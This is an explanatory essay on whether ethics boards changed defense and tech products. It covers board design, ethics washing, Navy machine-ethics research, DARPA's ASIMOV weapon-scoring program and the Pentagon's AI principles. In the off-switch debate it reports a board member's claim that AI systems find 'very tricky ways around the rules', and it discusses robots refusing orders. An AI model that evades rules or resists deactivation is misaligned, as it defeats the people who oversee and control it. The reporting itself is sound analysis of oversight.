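# Did ethics advisory boards change what defense and tech organizations built?

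## What ethics boards do, and how to tell whether one changed a product

An ethics board is a standing group that an organization asks to advise or rule on the ethics of its products, research or contracts. Its members may be outsiders, employees or both. Since about 2008, defense agencies and technology companies have set up these boards, mostly to deal with artificial intelligence (AI), robots and surveillance equipment. These organizations have also hired ethics advisers and paid for research on machines that follow moral rules. It is much harder to show that a board changed what engineers built than to show that it existed and met.

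### Why organizations set them up

In its terms of reference for an AI ethics panel, Britain's Ministry of Defence (2020) said it took the ethics of AI seriously in order to guide innovation responsibly, demonstrate British values abroad, keep the trust of its industry partners and reflect the values of citizens. A panel can help with foreign reputation and industry trust merely by existing, even if it doesn't change the equipment.

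Technology companies faced a different kind of pressure, a fall in public trust during the 2010s that newspapers called the "techlash" (*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023). They responded by publishing ethical principles, hiring social scientists and building software to check their systems for unfairness. Applying the principles takes more work, because somebody has to decide whether a given product is, say, "socially beneficial".

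*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists six jobs that a board could do at an AI company: interpret principles, advise the directors, oversee the release of products and research, help assess particular risks, review the company's overall risk management, or act as a contact for whistleblowers. The paper describes a board as an extra layer of defense that mostly supports or duplicates the work of other parts of the company. This overlap may be sensible for safety, but it makes the board's effect hard to separate from that of lawyers, auditors and safety engineers.

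### The main kinds

An outside advisory council is a group of academics, lawyers, former officials or campaigners whom the organization invites to comment on its plans. It normally has only advisory power, meaning it has a right to be heard but cannot stop a project. Its members have no career in the organization to protect, but they take longer than insiders to learn how it works.

An internal review committee is a group of employees that examines sensitive projects or sales before they go ahead. Its members know whom to ask and what the engineers are really doing. But as Schuett and colleagues point out, senior managers can disband it at will, and members who give unwelcome advice have little protection from reprisals. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* provides for such a committee, made up of company leaders. It recommends safeguards for powerful models, and top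 management can approve or reject its recommendations.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, now part of the U.S. Code, governs government advisory committees in the United States. Congress declared in the act that these committees "should be advisory only" and called for any law creating one to require balanced membership and independent judgment. Only the President or a federal officer can decide how to act on a committee's recommendations, unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise. A Pentagon board of this type therefore has no veto. The British panel also had no decision-making authority, and the ministry's senior civil servant chaired it.

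A few bodies have binding power, the formal right to block, delay or change a decision. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with such power, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI announced that a board committee would oversee model launches together with the full board, with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Such a committee is part of ordinary corporate governance, and its members are directors of the company they oversee. The authority to delay a release is also not evidence that anyone has used it.

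### Design choices that matter

Choosing the members is the first step and can determine the rest. A company's directors may appoint the initial members or leave that to a formation committee. If the company also chooses their successors, it can change the board's direction without overruling it. Schuett and colleagues therefore favor letting a board fill its own vacancies, and they would forbid the company to remove members because of what they decide. They also warn that the company can use money as leverage, and prefer indirect funding, for instance through a trust that the company endows several years ahead.

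The information members receive matters at least as much. Outside members depend on public information and whatever the company shares, and the company may withhold facts, present them flatteringly, send them late or bury them in long documents. A board can check what it is told against internal audits and talk to trusted employees, but members often lack the time. The Ministry of Defence expected panel members to give about two hours a quarter to meetings, with some extra work between them, and promised papers at least 48 hours ahead. Two hours a quarter may be enough to comment on draft principles, but it is not enough to examine the design of a weapon.

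Advisory boards get most of their leverage from being able to go public. Members can embarrass an organization by publishing advice it ignored, or they can resign publicly, and employees and shareholders may then support them. A board whose members have promised secrecy gives up much of this leverage.

The surest way for a company to make a board's advice binding is to sign a contract with a board that is a separate legal entity. Even then, the board cannot physically stop the company, and the worst legal consequence of ignoring its advice is liability for breach of contract. The contract may also allow the directors to override the board. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept such an arrangement. They add that procedural rules can weaken a board with strong formal powers. A high quorum or voting threshold makes the board less likely to act, and a board that can meet only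 when the company calls it cannot respond to an emergency.

### Ethics washing and decoupling

Ethics washing means using the appearance of ethical oversight to deflect criticism or regulation without changing conduct. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) stresses the motive of reducing public scrutiny and avoiding rules that would demand real concessions. Schultz, Conti and Seele (2024), in *Digital ethicswashing*, compare it to greenwashing, its environmental equivalent. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes it as treating ethics as a reputational asset when it should be a binding constraint. Scholars disagree about how widely the accusation should apply, a question Bietti (2020) took up early in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*.

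Decoupling is a gap between an organization's formal policies and what its staff do, and it can be unintentional. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a study in organizational sociology, distinguishes a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends. A company that promises to review every sensitive sale has a policy-practice gap if its sales staff skip the reviews. If they carry out every review but the same products ship unchanged, the gap is between means and ends. This second gap is easy to mistake for success because the meetings and paperwork are real.

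In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) show how decoupling can arise from below, through vague mandates, weak incentives and the assumption that another team is responsible. They interviewed 25 product managers, who run a product's daily development, and surveyed about 300 more people in such roles. Colleagues often regard product managers as gatekeepers who can stop a bad feature, but the managers mostly described their job as upholding standards that senior leaders had set. An ethics board's advice can therefore reach a product manager whom colleagues expect to act on it, but who thinks the decision belongs to senior leaders.

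### Five questions for each case

To find out whether a board changed a product, one can ask:

1. Was there a plan before the advice?
2. Did the body advise a change?
3. Did the organization change course?
4. Would it have done so anyway?
5. Did the change last?

The baseline for judging whether a board changed a product is a dated plan, such as a product announcement, budget request, contract notice or draft policy. Without one, a board can get credit for preventing something that nobody meant to build. The board's advice must also come before the decision and be specific, since a general call for transparency is compatible with almost any outcome.

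When ethics review changes a product, the change is often partial, so a yes-or-no answer can misdescribe the result. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. One had helped review a generative AI product in which the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused because it considered that capability a selling point, but it accepted more cautious settings elsewhere in the system.

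A decision is documented if the record shows the earlier plan, the board's advice and the outcome. A claim that the board influenced the organization has little support without a documented decision. Even a documented decision doesn't prove influence, because the organization might have acted the same way without a board.

To tell whether a change lasted, one has to check well after the announcement. In interviews, Ahlawat and colleagues heard about hasty patches, including a company-wide list of blocked terms that went live before public demonstrations and broke other systems. Several interviewees lost their jobs shortly before or after the study, which removed some of the capacity to keep earlier fixes in place. But some emergency measures grew into permanent projects. For military and police technology, the test is whether the change survived in fielded equipment, meaning equipment that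 users received for real operations rather than a laboratory demonstration.

### The camera maker and the pending law

In an invented example, a company that makes security cameras for shops announces in January a feature that will compare every customer's face with a list of suspected shoplifters and alert staff to a match. In February, legislators in its largest market introduce a bill to ban face matching in shops without written consent. In April, the company's ethics board, five outside experts with advisory power, recommends dropping the feature because it makes more mistakes with some groups of people than others. The company drops it in May and thanks the board in a press release. The bill becomes law in September, and three years later the company has not brought the feature back.

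The company changed its plan after the board advised against it, and the change lasted, but that doesn't settle whether the board caused it. The company's lawyers may have rejected the feature in March, before the board met. The chief executive may have expected the bill to fail and found the board's argument about errors convincing. Or the lawyers may have been losing an internal argument until the board's report strengthened their case, in which case neither the bill nor the board would have been enough alone. The board may also have only brought the decision forward by four months. The public record would be the same in each case. The fact that the change lasted three years is also weak evidence of the board's influence, since the law alone would have discouraged the feature from September onward.

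A legal memo from March would be evidence against the board having caused the change. If the company also withdrew the feature in places with no such bill, that would suggest the board had some influence, though a company may do that just to avoid maintaining two versions of its software. Better evidence would be a step the company took that the board requested and the bill did not require, such as deleting the face data already collected for testing.

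Rivals offer another comparison. Suppose that ten similar companies without ethics boards faced the same bill, and seven of them dropped similar features. The board's effect is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(drop, given the bill and the board) − P(drop, given the bill alone)

Judging by the rivals, the chance that the company would have dropped the feature without a board was about 0.7. The chance with a board cannot exceed 1, so the board raised it by at most 0.3. This estimate assumes that companies with boards otherwise resemble companies without them. If cautious companies are more likely to set up boards, this one might have had a higher than 0.7 chance of dropping the feature anyway, and the most the board could have added would be less than 0.3. Real cases seldom have ten comparable rivals, and often have only two or three, or none.

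The pending law in the example is realistic. Ahlawat and colleagues found that preparing for current or upcoming regulation was the most effective way to get product teams to act. One participant said a single lawyer could override any amount of disagreement among executives by declaring something a legal requirement. Ethics staff knew this and deliberately presented their concerns as legal risks. The written record can therefore mislead, because an ethicist may have prompted a memo about compliance and a lawyer may have prompted a press release about values. The interviews concern employees rather than outside boards, but an outside board has even less contact with product teams, and its influence is just as hard to separate from legal pressure.

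### What the record leaves out

Organizations publicize the advice they took. OpenAI's 2024 announcement, for example, presented its safety committee's recommendations in five areas and said the company was adopting them. Outsiders cannot tell from such an announcement whether the committee privately asked for more. If a board makes twenty recommendations and the company announces only the five it accepted, it looks to the public as if the company accepted everything. Board members have some reason to go along with this, since they also want their service to have mattered.

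Confidentiality hides much of the rest. Under the British panel's original terms, outside members could not disclose details of its discussions beyond what the Ministry of Defence made public. Officials did not at first publish the panel's minutes, though people could request them under freedom of information law; the ministry later put minutes online. Confidentiality also limits research on companies. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals and obtained 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or the advice of company lawyers. They also cite a survey in which 80 percent of people who audit algorithms had made recommendations that the client did not carry out. That is the share of auditors who had this happen at least once, not the share of recommendations that clients ignored, and auditors are not ethics boards. Still, it suggests that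 rejected advice is common and that little of it reaches the public.

Both biases make boards look more influential than they were. Secrecy makes them look less influential, because a project that a committee stopped before anyone announced it leaves no public trace, and nobody knows how many such projects there are. Open disputes do become public, because members who resign in protest usually explain why. The record is most complete for successes that make an organization look good and for conspicuous failures, and least complete for routine advice.

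A company's account of its board therefore deserves less weight than a contract, a court filing or an admission that the company had reason to avoid. American government committees are easier to study because Congress wrote into the 1972 Act that the public should know their purpose, membership, activities and cost. As a result, a Pentagon board with no power to decide anything may leave a better public record than a company committee that can stop a sale.

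## Navy-funded research on robots that follow moral rules

Besides setting up boards, defense agencies have paid for research in machine ethics, which means building moral or legal rules into a machine's decision-making. The U.S. Navy funds such work through its science agency, the Office of Naval Research (ONR). The Army and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which backs high-risk military research, have paid for similar projects. Ethical advice that became a working rule in a fielded weapon would have changed the product about as directly as advice can. It is fairly easy to trace what the researchers built, because they published a great deal, but much harder to find out whether anyone in the military used it.

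### The 2008 report

Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) wrote one of the first dedicated studies, *Autonomous Military Robotics*, at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) for ONR. They asked how engineers might program a robot to behave ethically in battle, who would answer for its mistakes, and how much risk was acceptable. Their standard was that the robot do better than human soldiers, especially at avoiding war crimes, not that it be right every time. They cited an Army survey in Iraq in which about 10 percent of soldiers and Marines admitted mistreating a non-combatant unnecessarily, and fewer than half would have reported a teammate for unethical behavior. Even so, they thought the standard would be hard to meet, because a robot would have to tell enemy combatants from civilians reliably.

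The report found problems with programming robots to follow fixed rules, which fail in unforeseen situations, and with having them learn from experience, which works best when a machine has one clear goal. It proposed combining the two. In the meantime, robots could follow the laws of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. The report also listed restrictions that would help even if robots stayed bad at recognizing civilians. The military could confine lethal robots to a marked-out "kill box", let them target only machines and weapons, leave out any self-defense function, or begin with non-lethal arms.

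At the time, the Pentagon planned to use more robots but had few autonomous weapons that this advice could have changed. Congress had called for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Armed ground robots such as the Talon SWORDS still fired only when a soldier gave the command from a safe distance. The Pentagon's 2007 roadmap for unmanned systems did not contain the word "ethics". Lin and colleagues wanted to guide the research without hindering it, and they hoped that early attention to ethics would prevent a public backlash. They did not ask the Navy to stop anything and saw no need yet for a moratorium, so the Navy could have accepted nearly all of their advice without canceling a project.

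Cal Poly (2009) released Lin and colleagues' report to the public that February, and readers have downloaded it more than 24,000 times from the university's repository. There is less evidence that the Navy acted on it. In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which required rigorous testing and human judgment over the use of force. The report had also asked for rigorous testing, but almost any weapons buyer would ask for that. The Navy action that most closely matches the report is the ethics research ONR funded in 2014, six years later, and the universities that received the money did not say their project grew out of the 2008 report when they described it.

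The report raised the possibility that the military would use ethicists as cover, citing their work as a reason to proceed without dealing with the risks. It said in response that outsiders could judge an organization's commitment by how much it spent on such research, and that it would be "readily apparent" if defense organizations ignored expert advice. Both tests are weak. An agency can pay for research on restraint while buying weapons that lack it. Ignored advice may not be apparent either, since the same report says secrecy probably hides much of the work on military robots.

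### How a robot would check an order

The 2014 project, Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots, was funded by an Office of Naval Research grant to researchers at Tufts, Brown, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Georgetown and Yale. The grant was worth $7.5 million over five years, according to HardOCP News, a technology site. *US Navy wants smart robots with morals, ethics* (Payne, 2014) reported that the Navy said it expected to use such robots widely in first response, search and rescue, and medicine, a list that did not include weapons.

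Matthias Scheutz of the Human-Robot Interaction Lab at Tufts led the research, and Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown, ran much of the work on people. They planned to work out which capacities make up human moral competence, model them, implement at least some of them in machines, and keep examining the results. The project was to end with demanding demonstrations in which robots acted ethically amid conflicting goals.

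A robot first has to understand what someone tells it. A commander might tell a robot that if it needs the medical kit, the kit will be at location Bravo. Taken literally, this makes the kit's location depend on whether the robot needs it. The RAIR Lab, RPI's group for AI and reasoning, worked on software that would instead store the fact that the kit is at Bravo.

Next, the robot needs its norms in a form it can reason with, so RPI wrote them in a logic called the Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus. "Deontic" refers to obligation and permission, "cognitive" to what an agent knows, believes or intends, and an event calculus tracks how actions change the facts over time. A norm in this logic has roughly the form "if condition C holds at time t, agent a is obliged to do X". A program called a theorem prover then works out what the norms require, given the robot's information.

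Proving things in such a rich logic takes time, so RPI planned two stages. Every decision would pass through a very fast check that used simple logic, and a slower process of reasoning would start only if the check found something ethically delicate. RPI's example is a robot medic that is carrying urgent medicine to a field hospital when it meets a Marine with a broken femur. The robot has to decide whether to interrupt its mission and, if it stops, whether it may apply traction that will cause severe pain but could prevent fatal bleeding. Selmer Bringsjord, who led RPI's part, argued that no finite set of rules written in advance could cover every situation in war.

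At Tufts, Gordon Briggs and Scheutz worked on refusals. In their 2015 paper *Sorry, I can't do that*, a robot that receives an instruction goes through a series of questions:

1. Does it know how to do this?
2. Is it physically able to?
3. Can it do it now, given its other goals?
4. Does its role oblige it to obey this person?
5. Would the action violate a norm?

If an answer rules the action out, the robot declines and can give the failed condition as its reason. In one demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot to walk forward off the edge of a table. It refused because there was no support ahead. The person then promised to catch it, and it walked. Explaining a refusal lets a person correct the robot's information about the situation. But the robot acted on the person's promise, and someone who had captured it could make the same promise falsely.

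### Two soldiers and one health pack

RPI's best-known example shows why a robot needs more than a list of duties. A robot that must give a health pack to every injured soldier finds two injured soldiers but has only one pack.

Let A mean that the first soldier gets the pack and B that the second one does. Write O for "it is obligatory that" and ◇ for "it is possible that". The robot's rule gives it two obligations, O(A) and O(B). In the standard logic of obligation, two duties add up to a duty to do both, and a duty to do something implies that one can do it:

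O(A) and O(B) → O(A and B) → ◇(A and B)

With only one pack, (A and B) is impossible, so the robot's beliefs contradict each other. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the rule no longer gives any guidance. Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu built a simpler robot with a minimal rule to rescue people, and put two "people", played by other robots, in danger at once. The robot sometimes dithered so long that it saved neither.

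RPI's robot derives both obligations and identifies a dilemma because it can't meet them together. It then searches for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack in half, and takes it if it satisfies both obligations well enough. Otherwise, the robot must choose one soldier.

People still have to answer the hard moral questions. Somebody has to tell the robot whether half a pack will help a soldier with a given wound, and how much help is enough. If the robot must choose between soldiers, somebody has to decide whether it should favor the one with the worse injury, the one more likely to survive or the one who is nearer. Daniel Kasenberg and Scheutz handled this last problem differently in 2018. They gave norms weights, so that a robot unable to obey all of them could look for the least serious violation. The robot can then compute a choice, but a person still has to justify the weights.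 They tested the method on a simulated vacuum cleaner.

RPI's demonstration ran in PAGI World, a two-dimensional simulator, where the robot had information on who was injured and how many packs it had. On a battlefield, it would have to gather that information despite smoke and damaged sensors. A better logic of obligation doesn't solve the problem of telling one kind of person from another, which the 2008 report had called one of the most urgent.

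### How people judged the robots

The project also studied how people would react to such machines. In a paper that won an award at a 2015 robotics conference, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues described a runaway train in a coal mine that was about to kill four miners. A repairman could switch the train onto a side track, where it would kill one. Some participants read that the repairman was human, and others read that it was a robot. They expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing.

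*AI in the Sky*, which Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Scheutz first presented in 2017, used a scenario closer to military work. Respondents read about a human drone pilot, an AI system or an autonomous drone deciding whether to strike a terrorist compound and risk a child's life, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. About 72 percent of respondents were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, and 51 percent about the drone. Among those comfortable judging, more than 80 percent said the strike should go ahead, whether a human or a machine was deciding. But they blamed humans and machines differently, apparently because they less readily saw a machine as part of a chain of command that could justify its choice.

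In an experiment by Briggs and Scheutz, participants ordered a small humanoid robot to carry out a task, and in one condition it protested and showed distress. The protest made people less likely to see the task through and less comfortable giving the order. That is encouraging if the order is wrong, but the same display would work just as well against a lawful order. Briggs and Scheutz also raised the ethical problem of using feigned distress to steer people.

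Designers can learn from these findings that a robot that copies human norms exactly might still disappoint the people around it. But people in the first two studies answered questions about written stories, and the third study used a laboratory task, so none shows how sailors would treat a robot on duty. None of the studies changed a Navy system.

### The ethical governor and the mission plan

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, had already worked on the case the Navy left off its list. With money from the Army Research Office, he designed an "ethical governor", a component that sits between a weapon's ordinary controller and its trigger. The name comes from the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine from running too fast.

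When the controller proposes to fire, the governor checks the proposal against prohibitions from the laws of war and obligations from the rules of engagement and the mission. It permits lethal force only if at least one obligation requires it and no prohibition forbids it. The governor then searches for a weapon and a release point that will destroy the target with as little harm to civilians as possible. If it finds no acceptable combination, the weapon does not fire. A human operator can overrule the governor but must accept responsibility for doing so.

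*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, retells one of Arkin's scenarios, in which an unmanned aircraft finds an enemy convoy inside an area where it may attack. A hospital stands just to the west, an apartment building to the north, and a taxi is parked to the south. The convoy passes the first check because it is a lawful target in a permitted area. The outcome then depends on whether some choice of weapon and aim point spares the hospital and the apartments.

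Arkin's governor can always do nothing, which RPI's medic cannot. This makes the governor simpler and in one sense safer, although holding fire may leave friendly troops exposed. Its weak point is again recognition, since a governor that mistakes a hospital for a warehouse will apply the rule for warehouses. Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008) quotes Arkin's description of these first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision". For the same Army office, Moshkina and Arkin's *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* surveyed roboticists, policymakers, members of the military and the general public about the idea.

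Don Brutzman and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, put the constraints in the mission plan. A person writes the mission for an unmanned vehicle as a series of goals. Each goal can end in success, failure or the violation of a constraint, and the plan specifies what the vehicle does next in each case. A constraint might keep the vehicle out of an area or require it to get permission before using force. Because the plan has a limited number of branches, software can check them before launch, and a commander can read and approve them.

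The vehicle needs no moral reasoning of its own for this. It can handle the unforeseen cases that worried Bringsjord only by stopping or asking for help, but it is clear which person approved the plan. Brutzman's group wanted the method to fit the control systems that military and civilian operators already use, which should make it easier to adopt than a new theory of robot ethics. That design aim is not evidence that the Navy fielded the method.

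### From stopping a weapon to grading it

In January 2024, DARPA called for proposals under its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). The acronym honors the novelist Isaac Asimov, whose fictional laws of robotics often break down in his stories. The program aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well an autonomous weapon performs in it. The New Republic reported a budget request of $5 million for 2024 and $22 million for 2025.

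That December, DARPA (2024) named seven contractors, including the University of New South Wales, the software company Kitware, Lockheed Martin and the research center of the weapons maker RTX. The agency stressed that the program does not build weapons or design algorithms for them. "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible," said the program's manager, T. J. Klausutis. DARPA's *ASIMOV* page describes a group of advisers on the program's ethical, legal and social implications who can guide the contractors. DARPA's announcement gives no example of this group's advice changing the work.

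The choice of contractors drew criticism. A philosopher from a rejected team told The New Republic that paying Raytheon, now part of RTX, to settle the ethics of weapons it would make sounded like a satirical headline. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for limits on military robots, replied that contractors make those decisions anyway. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, defended the attempt, saying it would be useful to know more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics at all.

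Arkin wrote *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* with two Lockheed Martin researchers on a DARPA contract. The paper draws on his Army-funded work, including the convoy scenario, and proposes a score for each of the Pentagon's five AI ethical principles. A 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and a 1 means it meets the legal minimum, as a military lawyer would define it. Higher numbers mean improvement on that minimum, and letters mark ethical abilities beyond it, such as deliberately reducing civilian harm. This is the clearest link between the early research and a later military program. However, the idea changed from a governor meant to stop a weapon from firing to a score that helps people know what to expect of a weapon before using it.

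Kitware helped to produce a more developed test. With DARPA funding, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *REBAR*, broke the same five principles down into 135 things that a simulator can observe, such as whether a drone detects a vehicle. For each one, the difficulty of a test is that of its easiest relevant condition:

difficulty = min(difficulty of light, rain, fog, altitude and so on)

If the rain is light enough to rate 20 out of 100, the test counts as a 20 even when the drone is flying high in poor light, so that success in a partly easy test doesn't earn a high grade. Scores then move up from the observations to the principles. Each level takes the lowest score among the items the drone passed, and a separate "confidence" figure gives the share of items it passed.

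Under this method, a drone's score can rise when it fails an item, as the paper's own example shows. In a first run, a drone passes three items with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50. Its score is 30, with 100 percent confidence. In a second run, it fails the easiest item and passes the others. The failed item drops out of the calculation, so the score rises to 50 while confidence falls to about 67 percent. The two runs average to a score of 40 with 83 percent confidence. Diller and colleagues report score and confidence separately for this reason, but an officer who looked only at the score would think the drone had improved.

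The researchers tested the framework on a simulated drone that searched for targets such as a mobile radar in 215 set-ups. The drone was good at recognizing both military targets and civilians, so the problem that had most worried Lin and colleagues caused little trouble in this test. It usually accomplished its mission, but it often marked targets when civilians were close by, even in easy conditions, because it didn't take the civilians it saw into account. The researchers concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

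That is the kind of specific recommendation that could change a military decision, but it concerned a simple search program the team had built to demonstrate the test, so there was no planned deployment to cancel. Applying the method to a real weapon would also take a lot of expert labor, and a simulator can't show whether the physical off switch works.

### Looking for use in the field

The published accounts of the ONR project do not mention any fielded system. The Tufts HRI Lab lists results through 2019, all of them papers on norms, language, blame and teamwork, including one on human-robot teams in space. The RAIR Lab offers its simulator, theorem provers and language software for download, and its demonstrations are laboratory or simulator exercises. DARPA's descriptions of ASIMOV do not mention the ONR project. This is only modest evidence that nothing was transferred, because university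 and agency web pages are not the most likely place to find a record of a transfer. A patent, a final report to ONR or a Navy program file could still show one.

Defenders of the research can reply that it is too soon to expect products. ONR's grant funded university teams to study the foundations of moral reasoning, and basic research is meant to supply ideas that others may use much later. HigherGov, a site that tracks government contracts, describes DARPA's basic research budget as groundwork for future technology. Research programs also often fail. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, has said that about 70 percent of its programs miss their targets, but that other projects often reuse what is left, according to GovCIO Media's *DARPA Chief Outlines Unmanned Military Tech Advancements*. A former director quoted in The New Republic put the failure rate at 85 to 90 percent.

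If the ONR project was never meant to affect equipment within a few years, it is unfair to call it a waste because no ship carries its software. Arkin's work supports judging such research over a longer period, since his ideas took well over a decade to reach a weapons contractor's research team. But by the same reasoning, the Navy cannot cite its funding of the project as evidence that the equipment of those years was under better ethical control.

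There is less reason to be patient with ASIMOV, which DARPA designed to give military testers a common way of judging autonomous weapons. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* gives the program's length as 24 months. One contractor, CoVar, won $8 million of the work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing*. The contracts date from late 2024 and the program was due to finish around the end of 2026, so testers have had little time to adopt its methods. The evidence to look for is a test report showing that a low score kept a real weapon from being used near civilians.

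## How the Defense Innovation Board's principles became Pentagon policy

The Defense Innovation Board, a now-abolished panel of outside technologists, advised the secretary of defense. As a federal advisory committee, it could only make recommendations. Its October 2019 report, *AI Principles*, proposed the five principles that Kitware's team broke down into 135 test items. Within four months, the secretary had adopted all five, after some editing.

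### The board and the request

The board had 16 members, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles*. Most were technology executives from private companies, Inside Defense reported. The chair, Eric Schmidt, was a former chief executive of Google and still a technical adviser to its parent company, Alphabet. Milo Medin was a Google vice president, and Danny Hillis, a computer theorist, had co-founded the company Applied Invention. Michael McQuade, who presented the AI principles to the other members, was vice president for research at Carnegie Mellon University. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the psychologist Adam Grant were also members.

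The Pentagon asked the board for AI principles in July 2018. Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, traced the request to the staff revolt at Google over Project Maven, which used AI to pick out suspected militants. He wrote that the military needed Silicon Valley's engineers and feared that more of them would refuse to work for it. Klare inferred this motive, but it fits the timing. He took part in the board's consultation, and his article appeared in the journal of the Arms Control Association, which had lobbied the board for tighter human control of weapons.

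The department had other reasons to write principles. It had promised them in its 2018 AI strategy, and in the defense authorization act for 2019 Congress assigned a senior official to develop ethical policies for military AI. The department would therefore probably have adopted some set of principles without the board, so the board's influence is more likely to show in the wording.

### Fifteen months of consultation

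A subcommittee of the board wrote the principles with Heather Roff, an outside expert. Starting in August 2018, an internal working group from about 25 defense organizations, joined by officials from partner countries, met monthly to help them. In early 2019 the board held expert sessions at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, with public hearings at the last two. It had to cancel the Harvard hearing because a government shutdown had closed the office that publishes the Federal Register, where advisory committees must announce public meetings.

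The board counted more than 100 experts and almost 200 pages of comments. The experts included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI; Yann LeCun of Facebook; an adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross; and Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The Department of Defense's *Public Comments* (2019) lists written submissions from employees of the contractors Raytheon and Booz Allen Hamilton, and official ones from the Red Cross and the Arms Control Association.

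The department's own people also tested the draft. The board ran an exercise with policy scenarios and a classified "red team" session, in which participants looked for weaknesses. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civil servants then scrutinized the principles. In the supporting document to its report, the Defense Innovation Board credited these leaders with helping it preserve ethical use "without compromising mission effectiveness", but its account of the session does not list what changed. The board started with 25 draft principles and ended with five, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*.

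### The argument over an off switch

The board voted on the AI principles at Georgetown University on October 31, 2019. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) list 12 voting members, five of them on the phone, and half an hour for the AI principles. Members spent much of that time discussing whether military AI needs an "off switch".

Hillis said that AI systems develop behavior their designers cannot predict, including "very tricky ways around the rules" he had tried to set for them. He wanted a reliable switch that either a person or an automatic mechanism could trigger. Medin told reporters afterwards that engineers could build one as separate hardware that supervises the software. The draft called for an ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that behaved in unintended ways. Some members thought this wording left too much to chance, Klare reported,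 and the board amended it to call for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". The board approved the report unanimously, in what Defense Daily described as a voice vote.

Hillis got less than he had asked for. The Defense Innovation Board did not require that every AI system can be disabled completely. It explained in a footnote to the supporting document that the military may already use weapons that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a higher standard for AI "could constrain the Department". The "or" in the amendment also means that a system able to switch itself off would pass even if no person could switch it off.

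### What the Pentagon changed in the text

Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted the principles on February 21, 2020. The Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the board's five headings and most of its language, but changes "should" to "will" throughout, which turned goals into commitments. The announcement does not explain the other edits.

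The board's "Responsible" principle said that "human beings" should exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of AI systems. The adopted version replaces "human beings" with "DoD personnel", adds a duty of care and drops "outcomes". The department can discipline its own personnel, so the duty is easier to enforce, but the principle no longer covers a contractor's engineers. Without "outcomes", an officer who uses a system carefully has met the principle even if the system kills the wrong people, although the law of war still applies.

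Both versions call for "appropriate" levels of judgment. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) criticized the word as open to numerous interpretations. The board had taken the phrase from the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. It quoted American diplomats, who argued that no single standard fits because the right amount of human judgment depends on the weapon, its mission and how close civilians are. That is a fair reason for a flexible rule, but such a rule leaves the people running a program to decide whether they have complied.

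The board called one of its principles "equitable" and avoided "fairness", the usual term among AI researchers, because the Pentagon does not want its fights to be fair. It expected the principle to matter most outside combat, for instance if software trained on past promotions repeated old prejudices. But it thought weapons should be "appropriately biased" to target enemy fighters and spare civilians.

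The board asked for deliberate steps to "avoid" unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people, in combat or non-combat systems. The Pentagon promised deliberate steps to "minimize" unintended bias in AI capabilities, which allows a program to go ahead with some known bias if staff have worked to reduce it. Both versions require only steps, not a result, so the difference is smaller than it looks. The Pentagon's version is broader in one respect, because it also covers bias that harms nobody, such as a maintenance program's tendency to misjudge one type of engine. It drops the mention of combat, but the announcement applies all five principles to both combat and non-combat functions. Neither version rules out bias that the designers intend. A targeting program that deliberately treated men of military age as more likely to be fighters would not violate either one, though it might violate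 the law of war.

Under the board's "traceable" principle, the department's engineering discipline as a whole should be advanced enough for "technical experts" to understand its systems. The Pentagon applied the principle to the development and deployment of its AI capabilities and broadened "technical experts" to "relevant personnel", who could include commanders and operators. This is arguably stricter, because good engineering across the department no longer makes up for a system that is hard to understand, though someone still has to decide which personnel are relevant.

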